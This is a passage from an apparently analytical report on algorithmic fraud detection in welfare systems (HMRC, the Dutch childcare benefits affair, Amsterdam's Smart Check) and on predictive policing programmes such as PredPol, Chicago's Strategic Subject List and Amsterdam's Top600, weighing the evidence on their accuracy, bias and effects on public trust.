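Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake by averaging annual income over fortnights. It sent debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people whose reported income did not match the average. Some shared their stories through the Not My Debt campaign, and others went to court. In 2019 the government conceded in a test case that averaging alone could not establish a debt.

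The British case is more recent and less extreme. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax agency, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. After it approves a claim for a newborn, it may not hear from the family again until the child is 16, so it can go on paying parents who have moved abroad. In 2024 HMRC tried using Home Office travel records to find them. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), this pilot led to 3,656 enquiries, and HMRC judged 61 percent of those claims ineligible, compared with 50 percent in its other child benefit checks.

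In the pilot, experienced staff first looked for evidence that the parent still had a job in Britain. When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it had to use temporary staff, who would have found this check too complicated. HMRC therefore moved the check to the end of the process, even though it suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. The travel records showed intended journeys, so a parent who cancelled a trip could look as if they had left. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin could look as if they had never returned. Anyone who had travelled to a European Economic Area country got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

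In a letter to MPs, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave the results up to late July. Of about 23,700 parents whose cases HMRC had closed, 14,400 were entitled to the money. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 parents investigated (90 percent) were entitled to it.

HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the checks. Articles in The Guardian and The Detail, a news site, exposed the problem and led to the audit office's inquiry, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. Within weeks of the first signs of trouble, HMRC apologised, brought back a simpler employment check and let parents confirm their eligibility by phone. It told the auditors that complaints and compensation had remained low. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200. But few people formally complain about losing a few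 weeks' money that they later get back, so the low numbers are weak evidence that parents did not mind.

### A harsh rule, followed closely

Dutch parents can claim state help with childcare costs. Between 2004 and 2019, the tax office stopped many parents' payments and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*. Under this "all or nothing" approach, a parent who had received €8,000 but could not account for €200 of her costs would owe the full €8,000.

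The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the approach for much of the 2010s. A parliamentary inquiry criticised it for continuing to do so after the disastrous effects had become known. Parents who had made a small mistake had little hope of winning an appeal until the court changed course in October 2019, and they got relief only once the affair had become a political scandal. The court apologised to parents in 2021.

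Officials who demanded full repayment from families that had made a real mistake were following the law as the highest court interpreted it. Their decisions were correct by that standard, but they pushed families into debt and helped destroy confidence in the tax office. The affair is therefore the strongest evidence from welfare that an agency can follow the rules and still lose its legitimacy.

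The tax office also made false accusations and gave 11,000 people extra scrutiny for having dual nationality. According to Gilman, parents had to prove their innocence without knowing what was missing from their files. This makes the case weaker evidence, because anger at the harsh rule is hard to separate from anger at the false accusations. The harshness also came from the law and the courts, so a human official applying the same rule by hand would have done the same damage.

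### Objections to the system itself

Civil rights groups and FNV, the largest Dutch trade union federation, took the government to court over SyRI, a welfare fraud detection system that had singled out mainly poor neighbourhoods. They won because the government would not reveal how it chose suspects, so they did not have to show that SyRI had accused the wrong people.

Rotterdam was more open about its algorithm, which let outsiders see how weak it was. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports that the model used 315 variables, 54 of which were caseworkers' subjective judgments. If a caseworker wrote anything in the comments field, the model recorded a 1, so praise and criticism had the same effect. Being young raised a person's score more than any other trait, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about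 880.

Few claimants could have objected to the algorithm at the time, since even the manual for caseworkers did not mention that the algorithm used their notes. Claimants objected to the investigations instead. One mother complained after investigators searched her laundry and counted the toothbrushes, and an official review upheld her complaint. The city suspended the algorithm in 2021 after a critical outside review.

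### Amsterdam tries to build a fair system

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. Until 2007 the city had visited every welfare applicant at home. Under the later system, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records or turn up unannounced. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, told reporters that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people" (Pulitzer Center, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025).

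Smart Check was meant to take over from caseworkers in deciding which applications looked suspicious. The city hoped it would find more errors while sending fewer people to investigators. The city predicted savings of €2.4 million a year and thought Smart Check could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, a second would investigate and a third would decide.

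The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, including the value of her assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses she had on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see how each characteristic affects a score.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, an AI researcher whom the city consulted, warned that such data can carry old biases into a new model. For example, if caseworkers had more often made mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to wrongly rate people in that group as more likely to commit fraud.

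The city then had to choose a definition of fairness, and it decided that people from different groups should be equally likely to face a wrongful investigation. That likelihood is the false-flag rate from the invented welfare office. Equalising it usually means flags are less reliable for some groups than for others.

In the first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city ran the same test on its caseworkers and found the opposite bias. They more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

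To correct the model, the data scientists changed the training data to give less weight to non-Western applicants who had made significant errors and more weight to Western applicants who had. The model therefore learned a weaker link between errors and the traits that non-Western applicants tended to share. In the next tests, it was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the city rated it 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers.

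Amsterdam ran a live pilot from April to July 2023. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications while a human also reviewed each one. The model flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than a caseworker at finding applications that needed a closer look. It was also biased again, this time in the opposite direction.

| Who chose the applications | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
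|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, in testing | Men and non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted model, in testing | No difference between Dutch and non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Women and Dutch nationals |

The reweighting may have overcorrected when the city ran the model on applicants who differed from the people in the old investigations. Chance may also have contributed, because a pilot of this size wrongly flags only a few people in each group. The reporters also found a bias against applicants with children, which the city had not looked for.

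Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that balancing the model by nationality would not guarantee fair treatment for migrant women, or for migrant women in particular postcodes. A city can test a model's fairness only for the groups it thinks of, and testing is harder for smaller groups.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, although its own test had shown that they were biased against the same groups as the model in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that this was also a decision and that it left the human bias in place. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several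 times.

### Why the Participation Council said no

Amsterdam's Participation Council is a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent welfare claimants. City employees first showed it the plan for Smart Check in the autumn of 2021. Its members persuaded them to use fewer variables and to leave out age, but remained opposed after two more meetings. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that using an algorithm was "disproportionate" because only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

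At that rate, the 1,600 applications in the pilot would have included about 48 fraudulent ones, and the city would have scored more than 1,500 other people to find them. Even a perfect model would have had to score those people, so the council's objection did not depend on Smart Check making mistakes.

The city reasonably answered that Smart Check looked for any major error, which is more common than fraud, and that caseworkers already read every application. A score does little harm to an honest applicant if it leads to no further action, so the 3 percent figure is a better argument against investigating many people than against scoring them. But when fraud is that rare, even a good model will mostly flag people who have not committed it.

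The council may well have been reacting to other systems' failures, but it cannot have been reacting to Smart Check's, because it sent its letter two months before the first bias test and more than a year before the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council's members were afraid of another scandal like the childcare benefits affair. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the risk of a discriminatory computer system was one of their reasons.

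Van der Vliet and other advocates also had complaints that a better model would not have resolved. They felt that the city distrusted claimants, who had to document every change that might affect their benefits. When reporters asked van der Vliet about the caseworkers' bias, she said the council had always called the existing system discriminatory. She therefore distrusted the city's whole approach to enforcement, including the work done by people.

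The city's handling of the objection probably did not help. It asked claimants' representatives for their views and made some changes, but went ahead after they had told it to stop. City council members learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, one of the members, felt that officials were informing them rather than asking them to decide.

Smart Check turned out to be neither fair nor accurate, so the case only comes close to showing that people can reject a system that is both. If it had worked, the Participation Council might have changed its mind, or honest applicants might have welcomed fewer investigations. De Koning doubted that the whole council would ever have agreed. Its members were also activists and representatives, who may have felt more strongly than most claimants. In the surveys described earlier, claimants were only slightly less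 willing than other people to let AI decide.

### The officials' case for targeting

Officials who defend targeting usually argue that the alternatives are worse. HMRC knew that its travel-data checks would catch some eligible parents, but judged this better than asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility periodically. It opened an enquiry into about one family in 290, whereas reconfirmation would have required millions of honest parents to fill in a form.

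Random checks would be even less efficient. Fraud and error account for about 2 percent of spending on child benefit. If the share of claims that were wrong was also about 2 percent, HMRC would have had to check roughly 465,000 families at random to find 9,300 ineligible ones, the number it reported finding with the travel data. More than 455,000 of those families would have been entitled to the benefit.

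This is a good argument for targeting, but not for suspending people's payments before asking them for evidence. At 2026 rates, a family with two children would go without about £45 a week. HMRC had expected only a "small administrative burden" for eligible parents. When it restarted the checks in March 2026, it gave parents a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments. It could have done this from the start, using the same data to choose whom to contact.

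Fraud is also a serious problem in some programmes. Gilman, a critic of automated fraud detection, cites an official estimate that thieves took between $100 billion and $135 billion from American unemployment insurance during the pandemic, or 11 to 15 percent of the money paid out. But she attributes most of today's benefits fraud to organised criminals who use stolen identities. A model trained on poor families' paperwork mistakes is unlikely to catch these criminals.

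The direct savings can be small, too. DWP told MPs that its model for Universal Credit advances had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. The department argues that its wider improvements to controls prevented much more fraud. Even so, £5 million is a modest return if the department loses much of claimants' goodwill by using the model.

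### Did people stop claiming or lose trust?

Some people who fear a system may give up benefits they are entitled to. The Dutch affair gave parents a strong reason to do so. A parent who had to repay everything was worse off than if she had never claimed, because she had already spent the money on childcare that she might not otherwise have bought. But there is little direct evidence on how many parents stopped claiming out of fear, and it would be hard to collect because parents also stop for other reasons, such as losing a job or finding a grandparent to help.

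HMRC's figures suggest another way that entitled people can go uncounted. The agency ended payments to parents who did not reply to its enquiries. By December 2025 it had confirmed 12,800 parents as eligible and 1,000 as ineligible. Two months later, the number of ineligible parents had risen to 9,600, while the number of eligible parents had risen by only 900. The most likely explanation is that HMRC was closing the cases of parents who had never replied and counting them as ineligible.

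Most of those people may have moved abroad. But an entitled parent who was too daunted to answer 70 questions would look the same in the data, and HMRC would count her case as a correct flag. Marks reported that the number of ineligible cases had fallen to 9,300 by July, partly because some parents had successfully asked HMRC to reconsider. Other entitled parents may never have asked.

Evidence on trust is also thin. The National Audit Office concluded that the child benefit checks had damaged public trust, but it based this on media coverage and parliamentary scrutiny, not on a survey of the parents. In the Netherlands, the members of the parliamentary inquiry wrote that a government that does not see people loses trust. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the British parliament's Public Accounts Committee, as saying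 that the government is "doomed to fail" with such tools unless the public trusts them. These are informed opinions, not measurements of how much trust the people affected had before or after.

*Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) is the first empirical study of DWP's targeted reviews of Universal Credit claims, a scheme that will eventually cover millions of claimants. It draws on interviews with 22 people who had been through a review. Interviews like these can show what upsets people about a review, but not how many of them trust the department less or leave the system.

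Neil Couling, a senior DWP official, told MPs that the department no longer routinely suspended claims flagged by its AI, according to *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. He gave "feedback from claimants and elected representatives" as the reason. The department still briefly paused some requests for advances in 2025.

### Compensation for people who were not victims

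After the childcare benefits affair, the Dutch government became reluctant to refuse people even when it had good reason to. In 2020 it decided to compensate the victims, expecting several thousand. It ended up paying 44,000 people, most of them €30,000 or more. At least 20,000 of them were not really victims, according to an investigation by the newspaper NRC, summarised in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 each, the payments to them would total at least €600 million.

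The dispute concerns parents whose payments the tax office had stopped. The government counted them as victims if the office had not sent them a letter, because they had then had no chance to defend themselves. Officials warned from the beginning that records showed many of these parents had received a letter. Ministers blocked the use of the records, and the government believed parents who said they had received nothing. A government audit later found no reason to doubt the records' accuracy. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's findings, but said it could not tell how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

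NRC's sources said that politicians and senior officials were afraid of seeming to treat citizens unfairly again. If they are right, the tax office's earlier conduct had made it politically difficult to refuse compensation, even with good reason. A survey of victims would not show this effect of lost legitimacy. The effect also makes the number of victims harder to establish. Estimates of how many parents were wrongly accused go up to nearly 35,000, but if NRC is right, no more than 24,000 of the people compensated were real victims.

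### Where things stand in late 2026

HMRC is again using travel data to check child benefit claims. By late July 2026 it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries, and nearly half of the first 650 or so it closed involved ineligible claims. The checks now exclude people who left Northern Ireland through the Republic of Ireland, and HMRC expects to save less than the £350 million it predicted in 2024.

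The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is running a limited live test of an AI model that selects Universal Credit claims for review. Staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), but researchers have warned that some claimants could be put at a disadvantage. Better selection could help honest people, since the department's targeted reviews had found errors less often than a random sample did. In October 2026 a minister told MPs that the department did not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). A review is not officially a fraud investigation, but it may feel like one to a claimant who has to produce months of bank statements.

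US states are under pressure to reduce mistakes as well as fraud. A federal law passed in 2025 will make states with high error rates pay part of the cost of food stamps, and some states are using AI to look for errors. The official error rate includes underpayments as well as overpayments, so a tool that found both could also get people money they were owed. De Zwart suggested a similar tool for Amsterdam, which would look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

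Repeated checks remain a problem even without AI. In December 2026 a disabled woman told a reporter that DWP had "destroyed" her life by repeatedly reviewing her Universal Credit claim, although it knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts (Disability News Service, *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit*, 2026). HMRC has said it will take steps to avoid investigating the same parents twice for the same reason.

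## What happened in predictive policing?

When a welfare office checks a flagged claim, it usually finds out whether the claim was correct. A police force learns much less from a patrol. Officers who find a stolen car on the street where a model sent them cannot tell how many stolen cars they would have found elsewhere. A predictive system can therefore go wrong for years even if each patrol decision makes sense.

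Place-based prediction estimates where and when crime is likely, so officers can patrol there. Person-based prediction picks out people who seem likely to commit a crime or, in some systems, to be a victim of one. A place-based flag may affect everyone on a street for a few hours, while a person-based flag can affect one young man for years.

The best-known place-based system is PredPol, which the anthropologist Jeff Brantingham launched in 2011, according to *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*. It treats crimes like earthquakes, which tend to have aftershocks nearby. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the expected rate of crime in map square *n* at time *t* as

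λ*ₙ*(*t*) = μ*ₙ* + sum of θω*e*^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*)) over earlier crimes in the square

Here μ*ₙ* is the square's usual crime rate, *tᵢ* is the time of an earlier crime, θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime triggers, and ω is how quickly the extra risk fades. The software ranks the squares every day and gives officers the top 20. It uses no information about the people who live there.

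### How the feedback loop works

A model sends patrols to places with many recorded incidents. The officers log incidents there that nobody would otherwise have recorded, such as drug deals. The operator then retrains the model on the new records, and the model sends even more patrols to the same places. This is a form of performative prediction, although the patrols may change only the recorded amount of crime, not the actual amount.

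*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop with one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn contains one ball for each recorded incident, labelled A or B according to where it happened. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols that neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If she comes across a crime, she adds another ball with the same label.

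If crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods and the urn starts with one ball for each, the share of A balls is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. The officer could end up spending 90 percent of her days in A because of a few early finds.

A small difference in crime makes this worse. If the officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime on each visit to A and an 11 percent chance on each visit to B, B's advantage compounds until she spends all her time there. If patrols matched each neighbourhood's share of crime, she would go to B on 52 percent of days.

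The researchers also used figures from Oakland, California, including estimates of drug use. The two areas with the most recorded incidents should have split the patrols about 57 to 43, but in the simulation the busier area ended up with all of them.

Calls from residents weaken the loop, because people can report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reported incidents count as much as those that officers discover, the researchers' formula sends the officer to B on 53.6 percent of days in the example with 10 and 11 percent, instead of the ideal 52.4. Under the same assumption, the busier area in the Oakland example gets about 60 percent of the patrols instead of 57. These errors are small, but when Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol itself, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

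If residents of a heavily patrolled neighbourhood stop calling the police, the model may therefore direct help elsewhere when they need it, and a larger share of the data about them will come from patrols.

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data before it reaches the model. Suppose an officer spends 90 days in neighbourhood A and 10 in neighbourhood B and finds one crime a day in both, so she records 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the operator randomly discards 90 percent of the crimes from A and 10 percent of those from B, about nine remain from each, and the model correctly treats them as equal. This works if officers and residents record crime at its true rate. The researchers acknowledge that reporting varies by area and type of crime, so their correction might fail in practice.

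### What the Los Angeles trial found

The main field evidence comes from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the algorithm and a human analyst separately marked 20 boxes on a map, each about the size of a city block. Officers received one of the two maps at random and did not know that there were two kinds.

With an average amount of patrol time, the algorithm's maps led to a 7.4 percent fall in crime. The analysts' maps led to a 3.5 percent fall, which could have been due to chance. The researchers measured crime across whole divisions, so burglars who moved to another street in the same division would not have made the patrols look effective. In separate accuracy tests in Los Angeles and the English county of Kent, 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime occurred in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts'. But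 the estimates of the fall in crime were too imprecise to show that the algorithm's maps prevented more crime than the analysts' maps.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used the same trial to look for racial bias. The mix of Black, Latino and white people arrested was similar whichever map officers used. Total arrests in each division stayed the same or fell slightly on days when officers used the algorithm's map. But officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the other map's boxes. More crime happened in the algorithm's boxes, so the paper also compared arrests per crime.

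| Division | Arrests per 100 crimes in analysts' boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes in the algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Only the difference in Foothill was statistically significant. These results suggest the algorithm did not make officers quicker to arrest people. But someone living in one of its boxes would have seen more arrests nearby, which could cause resentment even if every arrest was lawful.

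The trial compared an algorithm with an analyst, so it cannot show whether both sent officers to the wrong places. It also covered only burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report, so Ensign and colleagues would expect the feedback to be weakest there. Brantingham and colleagues agree that pessimism may be justified about models that use data on arrests or on crimes where officers have more discretion. They lacked data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. Brantingham founded PredPol, so he had a personal interest in the result, but the random assignment makes the comparison hard to dismiss.

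Poor neighbourhoods may also get too little help from the police. According to the Los Angeles Times, a team led by the researcher Chattopadhyay compared crime and arrests across Chicago and found that crime in wealthier areas led to more arrests there, while arrests in disadvantaged areas fell. Crime in poor areas did not always lead to more arrests. Residents of those areas could reasonably complain that police both watch them too closely and do too little when someone robs them.

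### Can accurate targeting increase crime?

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues that targeting can backfire even if the predictions are right. Police who spend more time on one group have less time for everyone else, who may then commit more crime. For example, if police can carry out 1,000 checks and move 400 of them to a group with a higher offending rate, everyone else gets 400 fewer checks.

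| | Targeted group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Checks spread evenly | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Offenders | 200 (10%) | 400 (5%) | 600 |
| Offenders caught | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Checks after targeting | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Offenders | 180 (9%) | 480 (6%) | 660 |
| Offenders caught | 54 | 24 | 78 |

Sixty more people are now committing crimes, but targeting looks like a success because the police catch 78 offenders instead of 60. Each check on the targeted group is also more likely to catch someone than a check on anybody else.

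This happens because the targeted group responds less to checks than everyone else does. Its chance of a check rises by 20 percentage points, but its offending rate falls by only one point. For everyone else, a fall of five points in the chance of a check raises offending by one point, so they are four times as responsive. The changes in offending would cancel out if both groups were equally responsive, and targeting would reduce crime if the targeted group were more responsive.

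Nobody knows how responsive the groups are in most real cases. Harcourt (2011), in *Minority Report*, admits this but guesses that groups with high offending rates respond less to punishment, because the reasons they offend more may also make them harder to deter. The statistician Shalizi notes in his review, *Harcourt contra divinationem*, that a lack of legal ways to earn money could have this effect. Without data on responsiveness, he sees no reason to think that profiling reduces crime in any controversial case.

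*Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2018) replies that profiling is always efficient if the authorities implement it properly. If proper implementation means sending police where they will prevent the most crime, rather than where they will catch the most offenders, this reply already allows for Harcourt's objection. Moskos, another reviewer of Harcourt's book, found its argument intriguing but more convincing in theory than in practice. The fall in crime across whole Los Angeles divisions is some evidence against that argument, at least for patrols that move to different streets every day.

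Harcourt also argues, independently of deterrence, that targeting gives more members of one group a criminal record, which harms their families and job prospects and may lead to more crime. He even opposes using risk scores to offer help. When Chicago schools began using a model to choose which young people to mentor, he objected that taking resources from those at lower risk could do more harm than good.

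### One score for victims and suspects in Chicago

Chicago's police used a similar idea on a much larger scale. From 2012 they scored people on their risk of becoming a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting. The scores became known as the Strategic Subject List. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, according to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020).

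Everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years received a score, even for a minor, non-violent offence. Someone who had been shot but never arrested did not get one, because the police gave identification numbers only to people they had arrested. The model counted arrests whether or not they led to a conviction, so an arrest could raise a person's score even if a court had acquitted them.

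Police used the scores to help choose people for visits offering social services, and could also use them to choose repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. A person who had been visited might face harsher charges if police arrested him again. Even when a model correctly predicted that a man was in danger of being shot, police could use that prediction against him. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that the scores also helped officers choose people for targeted busts.

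Officers often misunderstood the list. About 16 percent of people with a score were confirmed gang members, but one district commander thought 95 percent were members or associates, and another officer thought all of them were. The scores were also not updated from August 2016 until January 2019. During that time, a man who had stayed out of trouble for two years would have kept his old score, and someone arrested for the first time would not have had one.

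The city shut down the programme in November 2019. A police spokesman told the Daily Herald that the department had decided to end it after a review by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Money was probably a factor too, since the programme had received $3.8 million in federal grants that were running out. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the police had no plan for continuing the programme and had not obtained the algorithm from the university that built it. Chicago is an example of police misusing a score, so it doesn't show how people react when police use one well.

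### Los Angeles drops two programmes

Los Angeles had a person-based programme called Operation LASER, in which analysts scored people with a simple points system. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) gives the original rules. A person got five points each for gang membership, parole or probation status, an earlier arrest with a handgun and a violent crime on their record, plus one point for every "quality police contact" in the past two years.

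In each area, police listed at least the 12 people with the most points as "chronic offenders" and gave officers bulletins about them. Each bulletin warned that the person was not wanted and that being on the list did not justify a stop. But officers were also meant to seek these people out. A ranking like this always produces 12 names, even in an area where nobody is especially dangerous.

Giving people points for police contact could also create a feedback loop, since being on the list might lead to more contact. The loop was probably weaker than it looks, because LAPD staff said only contacts linked to a gun counted, and the inspector general found that most people on the list had few or no contacts with officers. The inspector general's review criticised the department mainly for choosing people inconsistently and keeping poor records.

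LASER also sent patrols to crime hot spots. Crime fell overall as police spent more time in these areas, but results varied from one to another, and the inspector general warned against drawing strong conclusions. Officers usually spent little time in the hot spots, and many recorded visits were by cars that were out of service or just driving past.

The police chief, Michel Moore, defended the department's data programmes, arguing that they had led to the lowest crime rates in years and did not use race or gender. But he and other leaders ended LASER in April 2019, a day after members of the civilian police commission questioned whether such programmes worked. One commissioner, Shane Murphy Goldsmith, called the decision a "recognition that the programs have eroded public trust", according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders*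 (2019). Campaigners had argued for years that the programmes led to excessive policing in poor neighbourhoods. The department said the data was inconsistent.

PredPol lasted another year, until the department dropped it in April 2020 to save money during the pandemic, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). Cost may have been the only reason, although PredPol may also have been easier to cut because few people defended it publicly.

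### Amsterdam's lists of young offenders

Few people on Amsterdam's Top600 list can have been there by mistake. The programme, which began in 2011, used strict thresholds for recent arrests and prosecutions, mainly for crimes such as robbery, burglary and assault. Each person had a liaison officer who coordinated punishment and help from more than 40 organisations. *The effectiveness of the Top600 programme* (Beijersbergen, Tollenaar and colleagues, 2023) studied 516 people who joined between 2012 and 2015. On average, they were 24 and already had 12 criminal cases against them.

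The city reported that people on the Top600 list committed 31 to 49 percent fewer offences after they were added to it. But young offenders tend to commit fewer crimes as they get older, and people cannot easily reoffend in prison. Beijersbergen and colleagues therefore compared them with similar offenders who had narrowly missed the list or never started the programme, and adjusted for time in prison. Offending fell by about 20 percent in the Top600 group and by more in the comparison group. Serious crimes such as robbery and assault stayed at the same level in the Top600 group and fell in the comparison group.

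These results do not show that the list made people resentful. The researchers could find good matches for only 43 percent of the Top600 group, and the matched people were older and had fewer recent serious crimes than the rest. Police may also have caught people on the list more often because they watched them more closely. But the study shows that a programme can choose its targets accurately and still fail to achieve its purpose.

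The Top400, which began in 2015, was for younger people and had much looser criteria. A child could qualify after changing schools often, witnessing domestic violence or having a brother on the Top600, according to *Fighting for algorithmic justice* (2026) by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Many of these criteria could apply to a child who had done nothing wrong. Bits of Freedom says that an algorithm chose some of the children for two years. Schools, police and "street coaches" then monitored them, sometimes covertly.

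Bits of Freedom reports that the programme stigmatised young people and increased their distrust of government. Its evidence comes from people who worked with campaigners, so it may not represent everyone on the list. Some of those affected were too afraid of publicity to campaign openly, and a survey would probably have missed them too. The Public Interest Litigation Project (PILP, 2022) used documents it obtained from the city and the police to criticise the programme for mixing care with control. It called on the police to stop developing ProKid+ and similar prediction tools.

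The campaigners threatened to sue. The city agreed to stop covert observation and to limit what it shared with schools, but the mayor, Femke Halsema, refused to sign a settlement because she did not think the city had acted unlawfully. The campaigners then dropped the case. The city's concessions had weakened it, and the algorithm was no longer in use.

The study of reoffending did more to end the lists. Gemeente Amstelveen's *Ontwikkeling Top600* (2025), a letter from a neighbouring council that took part in the programme, explains that a new approach would replace both lists from 2026. Organisations such as the police and addiction clinics would nominate people, and staff would regularly check whether keeping someone in the programme was still proportionate. Parents and people who had been through the programme would advise on it.

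The authorities also dropped the aim of keeping younger siblings out of crime. They had found it could stigmatise families, because outsiders might assume the siblings were criminals too. NL Times' *Amsterdam changes approach against Top 600 repeat offenders* (2025) reports the same reason. Even correctly flagging one brother could damage another's reputation.

In September 2025, the Algorithm Register's *Person-centred approach* still listed the programmes as in use. By January 2026, Amsterdam had abolished the Top600, according to Hielkema's *Afglijdende jeugd eerder aangepakt* (2026). At that time, the city was planning to train 15 to 20 specialist youth workers to build long-term relationships with people aged 16 to 23. It did not want anyone to see this as a lighter version of the Top600.

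Dutch police have also stopped using a tool that predicted whether individuals would become violent. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour*, the researcher Schuilenburg complained that nobody had reviewed the tool's risk factors since its designers chose them ten years earlier.

### Does lawful policing make people less cooperative?

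None of these programmes produced good data on whether residents became less willing to call the police or give evidence. Better evidence comes from trials of hot-spot policing, in which officers concentrate on small areas with a lot of crime, whether or not software chose them. This approach can reduce crime. Mohler and colleagues describe a trial in Philadelphia in which hot spots with foot patrols had 23 percent fewer crimes than comparable areas.

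David Weisburd and colleagues surveyed residents during a trial in three Californian cities in which police cracked down on minor disorder in randomly chosen hot spots (*The Possible "Backfire" Effects of Hot Spots Policing*, 2011). Residents of those hot spots did not see the police as significantly less legitimate than residents of other hot spots did. In a later trial in St Louis County, Missouri, Kochel and Weisburd found that extra patrols lowered residents' opinion of how fairly police treated people, but that the effect faded.

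These trials are the best evidence on intensive but mostly lawful policing, and they suggest that it need not greatly reduce public support for the police. But the surveys covered residents in general, most of whom the police had probably never stopped. If patrols reassure ten people and alienate one young man whom officers search every week, average opinion may improve even though the police have lost the trust of the person most likely to know about local crime.

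The trial of procedural justice training described earlier took place entirely at hot spots. But it compared two ways of treating people under intensive policing, so it cannot show whether the intensity itself reduces cooperation. It does suggest that police can reduce crime without making more arrests.

Studies of emergency calls measure cooperation more directly, but they concern police abuse. Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016) studied Milwaukee after a newspaper revealed that off-duty police officers had beaten Frank Jude, an unarmed black man. They estimated that residents made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls over the following year, with the largest effect in black neighbourhoods. Zoorob (2020) replied that the effect was not significant without an unusual final week of data. Desmond and his colleagues defended their conclusion.

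A fall in calls can also mean that there is less crime to report. To account for this, Desmond Ang and colleagues compared calls with the number of gunshots that microphones detected in eight American cities. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, calls per gunshot fell sharply. This is stronger evidence that people cooperate less after police abuse, but we can infer little from it about how they react to a justified stop or a well-chosen patrol.

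In *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014), the sociologist Sarah Brayne used two large American surveys and found that people who had been stopped, arrested, convicted or imprisoned were less likely to deal with hospitals, banks, employers and schools. They were not consistently less likely to take part in religious or voluntary groups, which suggests that they were avoiding institutions that keep formal records rather than withdrawing from society altogether.

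Many of the convictions in Brayne's data were presumably correct, so her study comes closer than the others to showing that correct decisions can make people withdraw. But she did not separate justified from unjustified contact. Some people may also have had practical reasons to stay away, such as an unpaid fine or an outstanding warrant. And although she adjusted for many differences between people, those who got into trouble with the police may already have been less attached to these institutions.

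### New laws and new disputes

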